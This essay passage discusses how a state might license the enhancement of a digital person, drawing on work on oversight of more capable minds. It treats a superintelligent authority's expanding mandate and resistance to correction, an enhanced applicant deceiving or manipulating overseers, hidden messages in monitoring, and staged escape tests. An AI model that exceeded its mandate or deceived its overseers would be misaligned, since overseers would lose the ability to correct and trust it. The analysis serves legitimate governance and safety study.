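In the application still on the official's desk, Ines asks for three things: more computing power, permission to run new code that she says has certain properties, and permission to live afterwards as someone whose aims nobody can yet know. How able the official needs to be depends on which request he is judging.

### Taking the application apart

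Computing power is the easiest part to oversee. Suppose the enhanced Ines needs three times as much of it as an ordinary citizen. The office can give her that allowance and meter her hardware, and her intelligence doesn't make the meter harder to read. The allowance also limits speed and copying, because faster or extra copies would have to share it. It doesn't limit how well she thinks, because a better design gets more out of each calculation. The limit also fails if she has hardware that the office doesn't know about.

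Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest judging whether such a limit is fair by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, society would probably ration births, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. By that test, a limit on Ines's computing power seems fair as long as it applies to everyone.

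An enhanced digital person's code is hard for an official to judge. But if she proves that it will stop within a second of an order, a proof-checking program can check the proof, and the official only has to judge whether the statement she proved is worded correctly. She can't give a similar proof about her future aims, because nobody has an exact statement of "she will not want to hurt anyone" for her to prove. Her present thoughts also may not show what she will want after the change.

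| | Leading overseer | In-step overseer | Trailing overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Reads a meter | Reads a meter | Reads a meter |
| Stated property of the code | Uses a kernel, and may spot loopholes in the wording | Uses a kernel, but may share her blind spots | Uses a kernel, but may miss loopholes |
| Future aims | Can predict her better, but may not know what she knows | May follow her reasoning and still be deceived | Can watch what she does, or refuse |
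| Main danger | The overseer | An endless race | Refusal of whatever he can't check |

Greater ability helps the overseer most with her aims, but it also creates a new problem there. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a later version of the paper on superintelligent authority, Rost (2026) examines a favourable case in which a superintelligent AI has one limited job in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The AI tries to do that job, human institutions can suspend it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it.

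Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Two of the failures are that the AI's mandate tends to grow, because it keeps outperforming everyone else, and that too much depends on a single mind. Better design might fix these. The other two failures call for new political theory. Citizens can't assess reasons they would be unable to follow even with full access to them, and they can't effectively contest the decisions of a mind that far outperforms them. In Rost's view, whether the arrangement can meet the remaining conditions, accountability and willingness to accept correction, depends mostly on technical problems that may yet be solved.

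Rost's closest historical model for a powerful agent who accepts correction is the Roman dictator. In 458 BC Rome gave Cincinnatus full authority to deal with a military crisis. He ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, although he could have served for six months. A state might enhance an official for one difficult case and then return him to his earlier self. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't. An official who had become more capable than everyone around him would have less to fear from them, and might sincerely believe that the state still needed him.

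In-step overseers are less likely to take over, but they must keep changing. If one citizen a month asks to go a step beyond the current limit, the overseers need a new enhancement every month, and someone less able has to approve each one. The overseers would also lose some liberty, because any who liked their minds as they were would have to alter them or resign. Bostrom and Shulman list pressure from employers among the ways people might come to accept harmful changes to their minds, and here the employer would be the state.

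### How refusal becomes a cap

A trailing official avoids both problems by refusing whatever he can't check. The strongest objection to him is that his own ability, or his office's, may then limit everyone else's.

Suppose he uses the stopping rule of Zhang and colleagues, and each check Ines passes doubles her score, so she needs five passes to reach the required 20. Under their protocol, a reviewer who runs out of rounds before the score is high enough rejects the claim by default.

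Suppose the office can spend 100 days on an application. If each check of a modest enhancement takes ten days, a safe applicant has time to pass. If each check of Ines's design takes 25 days, the official can complete only four. Her score stops at 16, so he refuses her even if her design is perfect and passes all four.

No law limits how intelligent a citizen may be, but the office has in effect set a limit, at designs that take 20 days per check. Under a stricter safety standard that cut the chance of accepting a false claim from 5% to 1%, the official would need seven passes, and the limit would fall to about 14 days per check. The state would have capped its citizens' intelligence without debating whether to do so. It would also be turning away people who might have invented better ways to check.

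In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that such a cap could wrong the people it holds back. In their example, a fictional company trains Emma, a human-like emulation, to be safe and useful, and reverses the gain whenever her abilities grow by more than a set amount. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful stunting, and say that letting her develop later would not undo the wrong. They also accept that letting her abilities grow without limit would be risky, so they describe a conflict between two duties rather than a right to unlimited enhancement.

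They don't discuss licensing. The official leaves Ines as she is, which seems less serious than removing an ability she already has. But if she could make the change herself, on her own hardware, the office would have to stop her by force, and that begins to look like removing an ability.

A cap might not even be safe. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines economies of emulations that double every few weeks. At that rate, a country with looser rules could soon dominate its neighbours, and other countries might abandon their restrictions to avoid falling behind.

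### Making the applicant do the work

The office can raise the limit without making its officials cleverer by requiring Ines to prove that her design is safe. She then does the hard work, and she can choose a design that is easier to prove safe. The limit depends on what she can prove rather than on what the official can understand, because a kernel checks the proof. One could check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would have been far beyond the limit for a human reader.

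This works only for claims she can state exactly. It also favours people who can afford to produce proofs, and it may steer citizens towards designs that are easy to prove safe rather than ones that are better to live with. Some safe designs may have no proof of manageable length, and their owners would still be refused.

Bostrom and Shulman's discussion of "treaty bots" suggests another division of labour. Treaty bots are AI systems that enforce agreements between parties who don't trust each other. If both parties build the bot together, the more capable one may hide something in it, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it and decide whether to accept it.

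A licensing office could adapt this. The office would write a small guard program that meters Ines's hardware and can stop her, and she would check it for anything that threatened her. Because Ines wouldn't have written the guard, the official wouldn't have to search it for flaws she had hidden. As Bostrom and Shulman say of treaty bots, the method fails if the less capable party can't design a good enough bot. The office could probably write a program that enforces a limit on computing power, but not one that recognises when Ines is manipulating somebody.

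Rival citizens can help with some of what remains. The office could publish her application and approve any reversible change after a fixed period unless somebody showed it a flaw that it could confirm. An official's failure to understand a design would then no longer be enough to block it. To discourage Teo from objecting merely to delay her, the office could require a deposit that he would lose if his objection was frivolous. But if every enhanced citizen wanted looser rules, they might all stay silent about the same danger, so the office should still refuse irreversible changes by default.

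### A short list of grave harms

The office could also ask fewer questions. So far the official has worried about whether Ines will still care about her friends. A liberal state doesn't usually check this before letting people emigrate, join a monastery or take a demanding job, although any of these might change them. If the office only had to prevent a short list of grave harms, such as mass killing, imprisoning other minds or taking over the office's hardware, it could let Ines decide what kind of friend to be.

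Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe this kind of oversight for dangerous technology, suggesting that a monitoring system might detect and intercept any attempt to use it for destruction. The same approach would let the official focus on what Ines can obtain. If mass killing requires a laboratory, he can have it watched without knowing why anyone might want to use it.

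Forethought makes a similar point about AI systems that do long tasks for an institution. Supervisors who know less about the task may be unable to judge every action, but they could still prevent catastrophic ones. But the supervisors Forethought describes test their subordinates often, and Forethought expects them to do best with tools that amount to mind-reading. An official who gave up those tools would have less reason for confidence, especially if Ines found a way to cause a disaster without a laboratory.

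A short list of harms to prevent can also be oppressive, depending on which harms are on it and who can change it. Forethought suggests that a dominant institution could keep its power with only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle in space. Preventing just these three things would make the institution's rule permanent.

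Lists also tend to grow. Rost describes three ways a superior authority's mandate might expand: legislatures give it more work because it does well, it exceeds its powers in a crisis and gains approval afterwards, or its job is vaguely defined. A trailing office is less likely to be given more work for doing well, but it could still expand in a crisis, and "grave harm" is vague enough to cover many cases.

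Bostrom and Shulman point out that a sufficiently powerful mind might create conscious beings within itself and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". They conclude that protective rules may have to cover harms that occur entirely inside a mind. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which can restrict the speech of billionaires because billionaires have unusual power to be heard. An ordinary citizen who imagines a cruel scene hurts nobody, but if the enhanced Ines could imagine a person in enough detail, that person might be conscious and need the state's protection.

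*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too human-centred. It compares the list to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's basic categories may no longer fit. Mind crime illustrates this problem, because if a person's thoughts can contain other people, it is unclear where her freedom of thought ends.

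### Consent to rewinding, copying and mind-reading

Rewinding Ines, questioning copies of her and reading her thoughts would help a weak overseer most, but they are also the most intrusive methods he could use.

Emma's trainers do all of this to her. They watch her thoughts, stage situations in which she believes she has escaped, erase her memory when she chooses badly, and delete whole copies of her. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in her treatment, including surveillance, deception, confinement and destruction. Some don't apply to Ines, because nobody created her as a source of cheap labour, but an office that used the same methods on her would need to answer the rest.

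Rewinding may be serious even if Ines loses only an hour's memory. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. On other views, the deletion kills someone. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. With opinion so divided, the state should probably not decide for Ines which view is right.

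She could decide for herself by consenting, but Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify what happens to Emma:

- The company would need her consent before it began the training that made her willing to give it.
- She couldn't give informed consent while it was systematically deceiving her.
- It would need unusually strong evidence of consent, because the treatment is harmful and mainly benefits others.
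- Her mind changes so much that her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

Ines is in a better position in some respects. She is already an adult with her own values when the office first deals with her, and she is applying for something she wants. She could also agree to some deception in advance, as patients in a medical trial agree that they may receive a placebo. But she would be under pressure to agree if she couldn't get a licence otherwise, and a copy made for questioning would have an interest in surviving that the original Ines couldn't sign away.

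Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent can't reliably protect even minds as capable as an adult human's. If employers want compliant workers, an unusually compliant person could copy herself until her copies formed a huge exploited class. A licensing office might have a similar but milder effect if it approved only people who agreed to mind-reading. The most powerful citizens would increasingly be people who saw nothing wrong with it, and they might not understand why others objected.

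A reward wouldn't necessarily excuse the intrusion either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a man who punches a colleague after helping her get a large pay rise. She may be better off overall, but he has still wronged her.

An official can therefore dominate Ines even if he surpasses her only in power. Rost applies Pettit's standard of freedom to an authority far more able than its subjects, but a mediocre official who can rewind a genius at will also fails it, even if he never does so. Unlike the subjects of a superintelligence, Ines can understand the official's reasons and point out what is wrong with them. For that to help, she would need a court that could overrule him. She would also need a way to satisfy the office without opening her mind to inspection.

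### A proof that reveals nothing else

For some claims, cryptography offers one. Zhang and colleagues call an interaction zero knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the validity of the claim. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the standard example in the 1980s, using the same kind of map-colouring problem that showed why rewinding works.

This time, suppose that Ines really has coloured a map of 50 countries with three colours so that no neighbours match. She wants to convince the official without showing him the colouring. Before each round, she swaps the three colours at random, for example turning red into green, blue into red and green into blue. She writes the new colour of each country on a card, seals the 50 cards in separate envelopes and puts them on the table. The official picks any border, and she opens the envelopes for the two countries on either side.

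Say that in her secret colouring, country 7 is red, country 12 is blue and country 31 is green, and that all three border one another. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Red becomes | Blue becomes | Green becomes | Border he picks | What he sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Red | Blue | 7 and 12 | Green, red |
| 2 | Blue | Green | Red | 12 and 31 | Green, red |
| 3 | Red | Green | Blue | 7 and 31 | Red, blue |

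Country 12 was red in one round and green in the next, so he can't piece the rounds together into a map. In each round he sees only two different colours, and every such pair is equally likely. He could have written an equally convincing record himself by choosing two different colours at random each time, so he can't have learned anything about her colouring from the real one.

If Ines had no valid colouring and the map had 120 borders, each round would give him at least a 1 in 120 chance of exposing her, as rewinding did. After 358 rounds, there would be about a 95% chance that he had caught her, and after about 1,650 rounds, her chance of escaping would be one in a million. She has to seal the envelopes before he chooses, so she can't adapt her answers to his question, and so he doesn't need to erase her memory.

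On a computer, cryptographic codes take the place of envelopes. No such code can both stop a sealer with unlimited computing power from changing the contents and stop an official with unlimited computing power from reading them. The office should choose a code that prevents even a mind as able as Ines from ever changing the contents after sealing. The contents then stay secret only if the official can't break the code. That suits a trailing overseer, who is unlikely to break it. If the state later appointed much more capable officials, they might be able to open every envelope it had kept.

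### What Ines could show in private

Computer scientists can turn any claim that has a short, checkable proof into a colouring problem like this one. Ines could therefore seal her design and prove that it had a property the office had published, without revealing how her new memory worked. The office would also need hardware it trusted to confirm that the sealed design was the one she was running.

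This suggests which of her duties she could show she had met without opening her mind:

| Duty | Could she show it privately? | What the office would still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within her computing allowance | Yes | An honest meter |
| Keep a working stop routine | Yes | Hardware that runs the sealed design |
| Leave her old memories unaltered | Yes | An exact definition of "unaltered" |
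| Run no unlicensed copies | Only on registered hardware | A complete register |
| Imprison nobody inside her own hardware | Perhaps | A test for what counts as a person |
| Not manipulate her neighbours | No | Human judgment, complaints |
| Keep decent aims | No | Her conduct |

Proof fails in the table's lower rows for different reasons. Ines can prove things about a sealed file, but a proof about one computer doesn't apply to a computer nobody has registered. Manipulation and decency have no exact definition, so she has no precise claim about them to prove.

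Privacy also weakens oversight. Teo can't find a flaw in a design he isn't allowed to see. If the office's published property has a loophole, a perfect zero-knowledge proof will hide that Ines has used it. The office might therefore accept sealed designs for changes it could reverse, and require open ones for the rest.

For duties that need judgment, the office could send Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which forgets each visit. They add that its code could be public, so that everyone could verify how it worked. Shulman has a more detailed proposal for countries that want to enforce a treaty. Each country sends members to joint monitoring teams, and every member can raise the alarm independently. The members' messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them, and their governments regularly reset the members to saved states.

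Inspectors like these could keep Ines's secrets from the neighbours and from most of the state, but they would still be reading her mind. If the inspector is a person, the office would also be erasing someone's memory after every visit, so the inspector would have to be a volunteer. Ines would be right to want a specific reason, approved by a court, before any inspection.

Leaving Ines's mind closed also protects her less if the overseer is much cleverer than she is. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that can build a detailed and accurate picture of someone's inner life from ordinary public behaviour, and suggest that it could violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. A leading official might build such a picture of Ines from an interview, but a trailing official probably couldn't, so people who value their privacy have a reason to prefer a trailing one.

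### Hanson's case for law

Robin Hanson would worry much less about Ines's aims. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for somewhere they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, and he doubts they would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He thinks people should choose their future robots the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want able, law-abiding partners. Once robots are far ahead, humans will be more like retirees, with few skills to sell, and will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live well if the robots used the same law to keep peace among themselves.

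*Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that modern societies keep the peace with distant strangers mainly by making commitments and monitoring key acts, and rely little on empathy or similarity. It recommends that humans and robots live among one another, so that many alliances include members of both groups, and that institutions treat the two groups as similarly as possible. It grants that people may have something to fear from robots and that values make some difference.

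Hanson is writing about robots, but his argument also applies to a trailing overseer of enhanced citizens. A court can order Ines to return stolen property without knowing why she wanted it. His advice also counts against a special legal code for the enhanced. A limit on computing power that applied to everybody would fit his advice better than a rule that singled out people above a certain ability.

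His critics ask why the strong would keep obeying. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author began as a sceptic and partly changed their mind, starts from the calculation that a powerful agent seems to gain by robbing someone if the property, minus the cost of taking it, is worth more than what the owner would have produced with it. Suppose the official's property is worth 100 to Ines, taking it would cost her 30, and leaving him alone to trade with her is worth 50. Robbing him gains her 70, which is more than the 50 she would get from trade, so she robs him.

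Hanson's point about a shared law changes this calculation. If Ines relies on the same courts to protect her from Teo, robbing the official might weaken those courts. If she would lose another 40 as a result, robbing him gains her only 30 and she does better to trade. But the enhanced might agree on a law that protected them from one another and left everyone else out, as aristocracies have sometimes done. They may also need general rules less than we do if they don't share our limits. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a lecture, argues that law is valuable partly because people have limited memories, are prone to bias and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers.

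Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that shared values would in principle be far better than trade, if that meant the AI wanted good things for us as well as for itself. If Ines cared about the official, she would help him even when he had nothing to offer. But he can't certify that she will, and Hanson's approach at least doesn't require him to.

Law also assumes that people fear punishment. Shulman describes groups of related emulations whose members would readily die for the group's aims. He imagines a war in which the winner loses 90% of its population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary citizens, but such a group could replace its dead with copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to aim its penalties at the group's goals or its creator. If Ines made a hundred copies of herself who didn't mind deletion, threatening to delete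 one wouldn't deter them, but threatening to close down the project they all worked for might.
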